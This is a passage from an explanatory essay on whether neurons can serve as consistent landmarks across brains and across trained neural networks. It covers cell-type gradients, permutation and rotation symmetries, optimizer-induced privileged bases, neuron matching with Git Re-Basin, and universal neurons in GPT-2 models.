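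The team obtained usable data from 1,227 neurons, covering 77 of the 90 neuronal types in the mouse motor cortex. The major families differed clearly. For example, neurons with the marker *Pvalb* fired fast, while those with *Sst* tended to rebound after an inhibiting current ended. Within a family, properties usually changed gradually from one type to the next. Among *Vip* neurons, the voltage response to a current became gradually faster from one end of the family to the other. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, the difference in gene activity correlated with the difference in electrical behavior at $r = 0.60$.

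Scala and colleagues suggest that cortical cells are better described as a few broad groups than as many narrow types. There are exceptions, such as chandelier cells, which are inhibitory cells with distinct gene expression and uniform firing. The researchers concede that technical noise may account for some of the variation within types, and that they had few cells for some types.

Their data went into the motor cortex census, so the two studies are not independent. But O'Leary, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Extensive and spatially variable within-cell-type heterogeneity across the basolateral amygdala*, found the same pattern in a deep brain region involved in fear and reward. Their 1,231 excitatory neurons fell into two sharply separate groups, which occupied two neighboring nuclei. A classifier trained on only 100 of the cells put about 92% of the rest in the right group. When the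 researchers used software to divide the neurons further, into six groups, the classifier made many more mistakes, mostly with cells near the borders between the new groups.

A gradient can still help researchers find matching cells in different animals, even without natural boundaries between groups of cells. In the mouse motor cortex, the excitatory neurons that connect cortical areas with one another form a continuous series from the upper layers to the lower ones, and their gene activity changes with depth. A neuroscientist can look for cells at the same point in this series in another mouse.

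### What counts as a type

Continuous variation would be less of a problem if biologists agreed on what a cell type is. Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, reports that they disagree even about whether cell types exist. Doyle is a plant biologist who classifies species, and he compares the dispute with the much older one over what a species is. The main positions are:

- *Essence*: a cell type is like a chemical element. All its members, and nothing else, share some inner property, as all atoms of gold have 79 protons.
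- *Property cluster*: the members share most of a set of properties, though no single one is compulsory, because some mechanism keeps the properties together.
- *Fuzzy set*: a cell can belong to several types, each to some degree.
- *Convention*: nature varies continuously, and people draw the lines because they need names.

Few biological groups have an essence in this strict sense. The property-cluster view has gained ground among philosophers, and it suits researchers looking for landmarks because it explains why measuring one property lets them predict others. Fuzzy sets suit types that fall between categories. For example, one type in the motor cortex lies between the *Sst* and *Pvalb* families in both gene expression and firing, and assigning it to just one family would lose information.

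Biologists also have to distinguish a cell's type from its state, meaning what it is currently doing or going through. Sequencing captures a cell at only one moment, and some genes switch on when a neuron has recently been active. O'Leary and colleagues thought recent activity was unlikely to explain the gradients they found. Most of the genes involved have no known link to activity, and two that are linked to it, *Bdnf* and *Nr4a2*, varied differently from each other across the cells.

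Even researchers who share a definition may count different numbers of cell types. Doyle points out that diverging species can separate in appearance, habitat and ability to interbreed at different times. This leaves a gray zone in which experts who rank these criteria differently will disagree. He suggests that shape, gene activity and location may create a similar gray zone for cell types. Biologists still use the concept, which one of them, Allon Klein, calls "poorly defined and incredibly useful".

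### Does type predict function?

Even if a cell type were perfectly reproducible, knowing a neuron's type could tell us little about what it computes. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, for instance, respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture under a particular rule, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. This fits with population coding, in which a brain area represents something through the joint activity of many neurons, so it can't be read out from any single neuron.

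A small example shows why such neurons are useful. Let $a$ be 1 for one picture and −1 for another, and let $b$ be 1 or −1 depending on the rule. Suppose the correct response is the product $ab$, so that changing the rule reverses the answer to each picture. No weighted sum of a neuron that signals $a$ and a neuron that signals $b$ gives this product. Now add a mixed neuron $m$, which is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Then

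$$ab = 4m - a - b - 1$$

and a simple weighted sum is enough. All three neurons could belong to the same type. An atlas might then tell a researcher which chemical they release and roughly where their fibers go, but not which of them is $m$.

The motor cortex census gives further reasons to doubt that cell types are reliable landmarks. Each type of neuron that connects cortical areas projects to several regions, and each region receives input from several types. The motor cortex also shares most of its types with neighboring areas that have other functions, so Callaway and colleagues suggest that its particular wiring may be a major part of what makes it motor cortex. In the mouse visual system, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other across layers and areas, and a list of cell types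 would probably leave out much of this pattern.

Different people's brains may hold the same information in different local layouts. *Hyperalignment* describes a method for matching brains by the patterns of activity they share. Landmarks are supposed to make this kind of matching by function unnecessary.

In other circuits, type is a very good guide to what a neuron does. This is true of the D1 and D2 neurons of the striatum, even though the original theory of their function was too simple. In layer 5 of the frontal motor area ALM, earlier work linked neurons that project to the thalamus with planning a movement, and neurons that project to the medulla, in the brainstem, with starting it. The fly's visual system has some of the clearest examples. Its T4 neurons come in four subtypes, each of which responds to a different direction of motion. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a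 visual system* points to great progress over the past 15 years in explaining how flies perceive motion, color and objects.

The successful cases mostly involve neurons with distinctive inputs or outputs. Type seems to predict a neuron's place in a circuit fairly well. It predicts much less about an individual cell when the content is divided among many similar cells, as in much of the mammalian cortex.

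### The Donkey Kong transistor

If the landmarks were perfect, would the usual methods of neuroscience explain how the system works? Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried those methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulator reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Any two working copies have the same transistors in the same places, so the chip has better landmarks than any brain.

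The chip's "behaviors" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during start-up and another did not. Someone applying the usual reasoning about brain damage would conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

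Jonas and Kording's *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015) introduced a method that infers cell types from wiring and position. When they applied it to a region of the chip, it identified transistors that hold a value in time with the clock, transistors that mostly invert a signal, and transistors that control how three of the chip's small memory stores exchange data with the rest. They call this superficially impressive, since the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the result did not bring them close to understanding the processor. That judgment is a little harsh, because the method sorted physically identical parts into groups with real roles using little more than their connections and positions. It could not recover how those roles combine to run a program.

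Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the study was controversial. One reply is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, argues that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate so that a game's programmer needn't think about transistors. There is therefore little reason to expect a single transistor to track anything in the game. Development and learning, by contrast, adjust neurons gradually according to how well the whole system performs, which may be why some neurons do track recognizable things, such as Jennifer Aniston's face. The author thinks the same holds for trained artificial networks, where researchers find far more interpretable parts than in a chip, but offers this explanation as a guess.

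*Hyperalignment* similarly says that designers usually try to avoid unplanned interactions between parts, while systems that evolve or learn are full of them. It adds that in such systems, parts with different structures can do the same job. This makes experiments harder, because removing one part may have no visible effect.

Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalizing from processors to brains. They say disabling transistors might have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. Chalfie's work on the worm's response to touch came closer to this because it dealt with a single reflex.

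## Why are artificial neurons interchangeable?

Unlike two copies of the MOS 6502, two separately trained networks don't match part for part. A network with three neurons in its middle layer is enough to show why:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs. $W_1$ has one row of incoming weights for each neuron in the middle, or hidden, layer, and $b_1$ has one constant for each. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ holds the outgoing weights, and $b_2$ is a last constant. Take these values, and call the neurons A, B and C from top to bottom:

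$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=1$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the three sums are 5, 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into activations of 5, 1 and 0, so the output is $3\cdot5-1\cdot1+2\cdot0+1=15$.

Now store the neurons in the order C, A, B. A permutation matrix does the reordering:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

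The new incoming weights are $PW_1$ and the new constants are $Pb_1$. The outgoing weights must be reordered to match, which gives $W_2P^\top = (2, 3, -1)$. The activations are now 0, 5 and 1, so the output is still $2\cdot0+3\cdot5-1\cdot1+1=15$. If the outgoing weights had stayed in their old order, the output would have been −2.

The same argument works for any input and any order:

$$W_2P^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PW_1x+Pb_1)+b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = f(x)$$

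The first step is valid because ReLU treats each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after ReLU gives the same list. The second is valid because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. The reordered network therefore computes the same function as the original, a property called permutation symmetry.

A layer of three neurons can be ordered in $3!=6$ ways, so six sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A layer of 256 neurons has 256! orderings, or about $10^{507}$, and the counts for separate layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of orderings for ResNet50, a common image classifier, at $10^{55109}$, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

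Training does not favor any of these orders. Suppose a second run starts with the same weights as the first, but with the neurons in the order C, A, B, and uses the same examples. Each neuron receives the same corrections as before, so the run ends with the same network in the order C, A, B. Random initialization usually draws every neuron's weights in the same way, so the two starting points were equally likely. Independent runs therefore naturally end up with their neurons in different orders, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

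### Interchangeable does not mean alike

A trained network's neurons don't all do the same thing. Deleting A from the small network changes the output for $(1, 2)$ from 15 to 0, while deleting C leaves it at 15. Reordering neurons doesn't change the network's output only because each neuron keeps all of its connections.

Artificial neurons start with random weights, and small initial differences between them can grow into different roles. If two neurons began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical corrections at every step and stay duplicates. Which neuron takes which role depends on the random seed. In a mouse embryo, by contrast, much about a neuron's future type can be predicted from where it is born.

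So the neurons of one trained network have distinct identities, but there is no correspondence that would carry those identities over to another network.

### Scaling and rotation

Rescaling a neuron, like reordering neurons, can leave the network's output unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$. If a programmer multiplies A's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10, A's activation goes from 5 to 50 but the network still returns 15. This scaling symmetry is a smaller problem for researchers than reordering, because A still responds to the same inputs in the same proportions. They do have to adjust for scale before comparing raw activations between networks.

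ReLU also allows a programmer to split a neuron. If one new neuron has 30% of A's incoming weights and constant, another has 70%, and both keep A's outgoing weight of 3, together they do exactly what A did. A wider network could therefore have two counterparts for one neuron in a narrower network. GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, allows neither scaling nor splitting in this exact form. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) lists only reordering as a symmetry of GELU layers.

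Rotation would be much worse, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of several. In a network without ReLU, nothing would stand in the way. Any invertible matrix $M$ could mix the neurons, and $M^{-1}$ could undo the mixing in the next layer:

$$W_2M^{-1}\,M W_1x = W_2W_1x$$

ReLU generally prevents this. Take two neurons whose sums are $(1,-1)$. ReLU makes them $(1,0)$. Now rotate first, by 45 degrees:

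$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither number is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. Without the rotation, ReLU would have changed the −1 to 0, so this is a different network.

The axes of an MLP layer, one per neuron, form a privileged basis, which is a set of directions that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. This gives researchers a reason to examine individual neurons instead of arbitrary mixtures of them, though it doesn't guarantee that any neuron will make sense to a person. It also doesn't show which of these directions to compare with which direction in another network.

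### How far the residual stream lacks a privileged basis

In a transformer, the residual stream should have no privileged basis. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so a programmer can rotate the stream and compensate by building the opposite rotation into every matrix that touches it. The one complication is normalization, which rescales the numbers before each layer reads them. A common version, RMSNorm, divides them by their overall magnitude, which a rotation doesn't change.

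*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested whether trained models fit this theory. If features pointed in random directions, each would put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on any one of the $d$ coordinates. The language model in the study had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, so each coordinate's share would be about one thirty-sixth. But other work had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and a typical layer of this model had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values.

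As a more general test they used kurtosis, which measures how often a set of numbers includes extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates should have a kurtosis close to that if no axis is special. In the trained model, their kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

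Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Switching to a form of RMSNorm left them in place, so the original normalization wasn't responsible. Rotating the whole trained model changed its loss (its average prediction error) by less than changing the random seed would, so the finished model doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values no longer lined up with the stream's coordinates. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the training algorithm, but they didn't claim to have proved it.

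Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has been. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3,4)$. Plain gradient descent moves along $(3,4)$, but Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, along $(1,1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(5,0)$, Adam moves only along the first new axis, which is the direction $(3,4)$ in the old axes. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore follows a path that depends on the choice of axes.

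Two later results support the suspicion. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduces the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and finds no privileged basis when plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests a related symmetry inside attention heads by training "twin" models. A head compares tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product affects the result. Singh rotated both matrices in one twin, so that the two models started out computing the same function, and trained them on the same data in the same order. Control twins differed only by tiny random changes to the weights.

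Under SGD, the rotated twins stayed as close together as the controls. Under Adam, at the first step they separated about 10,000 times as much as the controls, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%. The models were small transformers that learned addition modulo 47, but Singh also saw the split at the width of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

Rotating the stream did no harm in Elhage and colleagues' experiment, but *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a rotation. That rotation mixed weights from all over the model, while Elhage and colleagues' rotation changed only the axes in which layers exchange information.

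However, Adam does not help match coordinates across models because, as Singh notes, it treats reordered coordinates alike. It can make some coordinate extreme, but it does not favor coordinate 17 over coordinate 512.

### What stays fixed

Some things don't move under any of these changes. The first input is the same pixel in both networks, or the same word if both models use the same vocabulary, and the first output stands for the same category or token. Besides the order of the layers, the designer fixes the kind of each component, so nobody will confuse an attention head with an MLP neuron. Within those limits, a transformer allows the following changes, most of them from Theus and colleagues' list:

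| Part | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | None |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering, rescaling, splitting |
| Attention heads | Reordering; splitting; invertible changes of axes inside a head |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One rotation, shared by all layers |

The order of the layers is an imperfect landmark. Ainsworth and colleagues note that features can move between layers, so one network could compute in its fifth layer what another computes in its fourth. Fixed inputs are more useful. A first-layer neuron's weights refer to particular pixels, so a researcher can compare them directly with the weights of a first-layer neuron in another network. In the second layer, the weights refer to first-layer neurons, and she has to match those neurons between the networks before she can compare the weights.

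### Matching two networks after training

If training doesn't produce a common order, researchers can look for one afterwards. They give each possible pair of neurons, one from each network, a similarity score, and then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total. This is an assignment problem, and taking the best-looking pair first can give the wrong answer. Suppose the scores are:

| | Neuron 1, second network | Neuron 2, second network | Neuron 3, second network |
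|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron 1, first network** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Neuron 2, first network** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Neuron 3, first network** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Pairing neuron 1 with neuron 1 because their score of 0.9 is the highest leaves neuron 2 in a pair that scores 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 1 and 3 with 3 gives 2.3. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the standard solution, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best order for a 256-neuron layer without trying all $10^{507}$ of them. Its running time grows only as a power of the number of neurons.

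*Git Re-Basin* made this approach well known. Ainsworth and colleagues scored neurons in two ways. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike to the same examples, and it can treat each layer separately. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. It needs no data, but it is harder because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neighboring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the full problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Their program instead finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes.

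To check a matching, they averaged the two networks' weights. If neuron 5 detects curves in one network and fur in the other, a neuron with the average of their weights will probably detect neither. The measure is the loss barrier. If $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are all the weights of the two networks, $\pi$ is the reordering and $L$ is the loss, then

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

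Matching removed the barrier for networks that classify handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it lowered the barrier by 67%. A barrier also remained for networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 and for networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training might never find them. They concluded that permutation was a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

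In its review of earlier results, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) also reports that matching works better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones. The paper extends weight matching to models that send each input to only some of their components. Theus and colleagues studied ordinary transformers, where the residual stream can differ by a rotation that reordering cannot undo. They trained two small six-layer GPT-2-style models from different starting points. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35. Activation matching lowered it only to 4.04, while weight matching, which included a rotation estimated from the weights, lowered it to 1.57. When they then used the training loss to adjust the alignment, the barrier was 1.58 with only reordering allowed in the residual stream and 0.41 with rotation allowed.

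In the usual units for this loss, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst averaged model typically gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that the originals do. At 0.41, it gives about two thirds. For small image transformers, the adjusted alignment brought the barrier to zero. The adjustment improved on weight matching mostly by refining the rotation, and it left the neuron pairs that weight matching had found essentially unchanged.

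These results show that separately trained networks can be much more alike than their raw weights suggest. They are weaker evidence that every neuron has a real counterpart. The algorithm assigns every neuron a partner, even if it has no true match, much as random scores produce many mutual best matches between two cell atlases. A low barrier also describes the network as a whole rather than individual neurons. Realignment can fail even for networks that started as the same function. Singh trained such twins on text with Adam, then rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible. Averaging them still raised the loss slightly, by 0.052. The increase was about zero for twins trained with the methods that are unaffected by rotation.

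Matching neurons across networks is still useful. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) applies *Git Re-Basin* to put the neurons of different networks in a common order before training another model to generate new network weights. But if neurons are matched by their activations, finding that they respond similarly is not a discovery, just as it is not a discovery that a car detector responds to cars if it was chosen for that response. Matching by weights seems closer to identifying a fly neuron by its shape, but a network's weights completely determine its responses, so they are not evidence independent of those responses.

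### Giving neurons fixed identities

A designer can instead try to break permutation symmetry before training. One method freezes a random selection of connections at random values and uses the same selection in every run. Neuron 17, for example, then has the same distinctive set of frozen connections each time. If this gives each neuron the same role in every run, researchers can average two networks without first matching their neurons. Bürgin and colleagues call this consistent assignment of features to neurons across seeds "neuron identifiability" and explain why some attempts to achieve it fail.

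A simplified version of one of their examples has two signals, four inputs and two neurons. The first signal reaches input 1 at full strength and input 2 at a tenth of that strength. The second reaches input 3 at full strength and input 4 at a tenth. Neuron 1 is connected only to inputs 1 and 4, and neuron 2 only to inputs 2 and 3, so each can detect either signal. But neuron 1 needs a weight ten times as large as neuron 2 does to detect the second signal, because it receives only the faint copy. Training tends to favor small weights, often through an explicit penalty on their squares, and the penalty on that weight would be 100 times as large. So neuron 1 will usually learn to detect the first signal. If both copies of each signal were equally strong, the two neurons would still have different connections, but training would not favor either neuron for either signal.

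Real inputs are often redundant. A neuron that loses its connection to one pixel can usually get the same information from neighboring pixels. Removing connections may therefore leave neurons interchangeable in practice, even when it breaks the mathematical symmetry between them.

Large frozen weights work better if they differ in many directions. Bürgin and colleagues estimate that the smallest gap between the frozen parts of any two neurons shrinks as $m^{-2/k}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. For 256 neurons and $k=50$, this factor is about 0.8. For $k=1$, it is about 1/65,000, so some neurons would be nearly identical. The researchers think similar crowding explains why freezing only each neuron's constant, the $b_i$ in the formula, failed in earlier experiments.

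The drawback of large frozen weights is that they limit what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the trainable part is small enough relative to the frozen part, a two-layer network stays close to one with random features and can't approximate some functions well.

### How brains break the symmetries

Simple models of brain circuits, built from neurons and connection weights, have the same symmetries as artificial networks. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) ask which biological facts break each symmetry.

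Energy use breaks scaling symmetry in the brain, because larger signals and stronger synapses require more energy. In the three-neuron network, the squares of A's weights add up to 14: 5 for the incoming weights and 9 for the outgoing one. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $c$ changes the total to $5c^2+9/c^2$. This is more than 500 at $c=10$ and reaches its minimum, about 13.4, at $c\approx1.16$. If the brain's energy use grew with this total, only one scale would be best.

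Rotation symmetry breaks because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Suppose two neurons have to signal two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, while keeping their average squared rates low. If each neuron signals one quantity, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its rate from going negative, and its average squared rate is $1+\frac13$. If the neurons signal 45-degree mixtures instead, each needs a baseline of $\sqrt2$, and its average squared rate is $2+\frac13$. The total for both neurons is about 2.7 with separate signals and 4.7 with mixtures. If negative rates were allowed, neither code would need a baseline and the two totals would be equal.

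This gives a reason to expect neurons that each encode a single variable, such as the grid cells that help an animal keep track of its position. But if the two variables are never extreme at the same time, neurons that mix them can use less energy. Whittington and Dorrell cite work that uses this condition to explain when grid cells shift their pattern toward a reward.

Permutation symmetry leaves open which neuron signals which quantity, and it breaks only when neurons face different constraints. One such constraint is wiring length. Long fibers take up space and energy, so it is more efficient to put neurons with similar responses close together. Researchers have produced brain-like maps in artificial networks by adding a penalty of this kind. But a map and its mirror image have the same wiring length, so something else has to determine which of the two forms.

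Genetic cell types are the other major source of landmarks. Whittington and Dorrell's examples include dopamine neurons, the D1 and D2 neurons of the striatum, and the division between excitatory neurons, which release glutamate, and inhibitory neurons, which release GABA. Animals inherit these differences, so cell types identify corresponding groups of neurons in different animals. Neurons of the same type are still interchangeable. If 256 neurons belong to two types of 128 each, the number of permitted orders falls from about $10^{507}$ to about $10^{431}$.

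On this account, artificial networks have rough equivalents of the first two constraints. ReLU activations can't be negative, and many training methods penalize large weights. But ordinary networks lack the constraints that differ from neuron to neuron.

Whittington and Dorrell go further and argue that few biological details restrict which algorithms a brain can use. They distinguish details that constrain an algorithm from those that only support it. In a computer, finite memory limits what programs can do, but the chemical treatment of the silicon doesn't, even though it is vital. They tentatively suggest that ion channels, dendrites, gene expression and the exact timing of spikes matter less in most known cases. They think cortical layers and neurotransmitters shape how the brain carries out an algorithm, but not which algorithm it uses.

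If Whittington and Dorrell are right, the landmarks most useful to experimenters may reveal fairly little about the algorithm. A neuroscientist needs the D1 receptor gene to activate the right cells, even if a brain with other labels could select actions in the same way. Whittington and Dorrell advise theorists to learn as many details as possible, because experiments depend on those details.

Their best evidence comes from navigation, where artificial networks trained to track position from their own movements learn mechanisms like those in the fly's brain and the mammalian entorhinal cortex. They also say researchers learned about action selection by studying D1 and D2 neurons, although later experiments have complicated the simple go and no-go account.

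They concede that the thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes and working out how, and most of their examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They point out that in vision, researchers don't know the algorithm and often don't even know the task.

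## Do the same parts reappear in independently trained networks?

Training doesn't put neurons in a fixed order, but it might still produce recognizable types. A neuron in a mouse's cortex has no numbered place either, and neuroscientists identify it by its region and cell type. If every language model had a few neurons that respond to commas, a researcher could look for them in a new model much as a neuroscientist looks for parvalbumin cells.

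Every part of a frozen network already has an address and can be accessed. A recurring part therefore has to be useful as a landmark in the other two ways, by helping researchers match parts across networks and by giving them prior knowledge about a network that nobody has studied yet.

### Neurons with a counterpart

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons under conditions that favored finding them. They compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first model, they then found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

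With so many candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high even for a neuron with no real counterpart. The team therefore computed a baseline. It mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model at random, which is roughly a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. The score for neuron $i$ is

$$\text{excess}_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

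where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. Suppose a neuron's best match correlates at 0.8 in every model. If the best mixtures only reach 0.25, its score is 0.55. If they reach 0.6, its score is 0.2. In that case the other models hold much of the same information, but no single neuron stands out as the one that carries it.

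Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, met it. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universality may become rarer as models grow, but testing this would require larger models trained from several seeds. Neurons with a good match in one model usually had good matches in the others too, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

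A share of 1–5% is small compared with the fly, where nearly every neuron mapped in one animal has a counterpart in another, but not compared with mouse cortex, where nobody expects to match individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. The rest of the information could still recur as directions that involve many neurons, which dictionary learning is designed to find.

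### Neuron families

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. To sort them, the team wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a yes-or-no property accounts for, such as whether the token contains a digit. The main families were:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common (layers count from 0) |
|---|---|---|
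| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada | No fixed depth reported |

The unigram family includes "alphabet" neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less to tokens that begin with it. The team found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters.

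Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, one model had 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. So the correspondence between models is often between groups of neurons, as it is with the D1 neurons of two mice. The score allows several neurons to share one best match, so it doesn't show whether a group has the same number of neurons in each model.

The matching used activations, so we would expect an alphabet neuron's counterpart to respond to the same letter. From the known families, a researcher opening a new GPT-2-style model can expect unigram neurons in the first two layers, but she has to test the neurons' responses to find out which ones they are.

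Comparing neurons by their weights partly avoids this circularity. A neuron's outgoing weights affect the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and models with the same vocabulary score the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues calculated each neuron's direct effect on every token's score. Some neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Others lower the scores of such a set. They could identify both kinds from the shape of the distribution of effects, without running any text through the model. In all five models, neurons that raise scores became more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that lower scores abruptly outnumbered them near the last layer. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters also showed largely this pattern.

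The team then measured activations and found that the neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token actually is a year. They may be lowering the probability of a guess that is plausible but uncertain. The selection method didn't guarantee this result, because the team picked the neurons by their outgoing weights, which don't determine which inputs activate them. The approach resembles identifying a D1 neuron by where it projects and then recording when it fires.

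The researchers noticed another neuron because it had large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Just before predicting, the model rescales the residual stream by its overall size. This neuron writes a large value in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the predictions, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and makes the model less confident. The researchers confirmed this by setting the neuron's activation by hand, though in some cases a higher activation increased confidence. They also found a similar neuron and one with the opposite effect in GPT-2 small. The combination of large weights and little direct effect is close to a proper landmark, since a researcher can search for it in another model before knowing what the neuron does.

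### When the counterparts appear

A landmark that appeared only at the end of training would be no help in studying how a network develops. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied much the same test to five GPT-2 small models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens and compared one reference model with each of the others separately. The average share of universal neurons was:

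| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth had therefore happened before the first measurement. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five.

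Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable. A researcher can therefore use a neuron's number as an address to follow it through much of training. The result is weaker evidence that particular neurons correspond across networks, because the measure counts a neuron as persistent if it has any good match at both checkpoints, even if the matching neuron has changed.

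Nandan and colleagues also set the activations of all universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's next-token probabilities substantially, most of all when they did it in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had very little effect. If they removed all the non-universal neurons, this result would mean that a model hardly needs about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is difficult to believe, but the paper does not report how many they removed. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layer. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether removing universal neurons has a large effect because they are universal or for another reason, such as their large weights.

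### Stripes and branches in vision networks

In 2021, researchers reported larger recurring structures in image classifiers. Olah's "tissue" and "brain region" analogies come from two of these structures.

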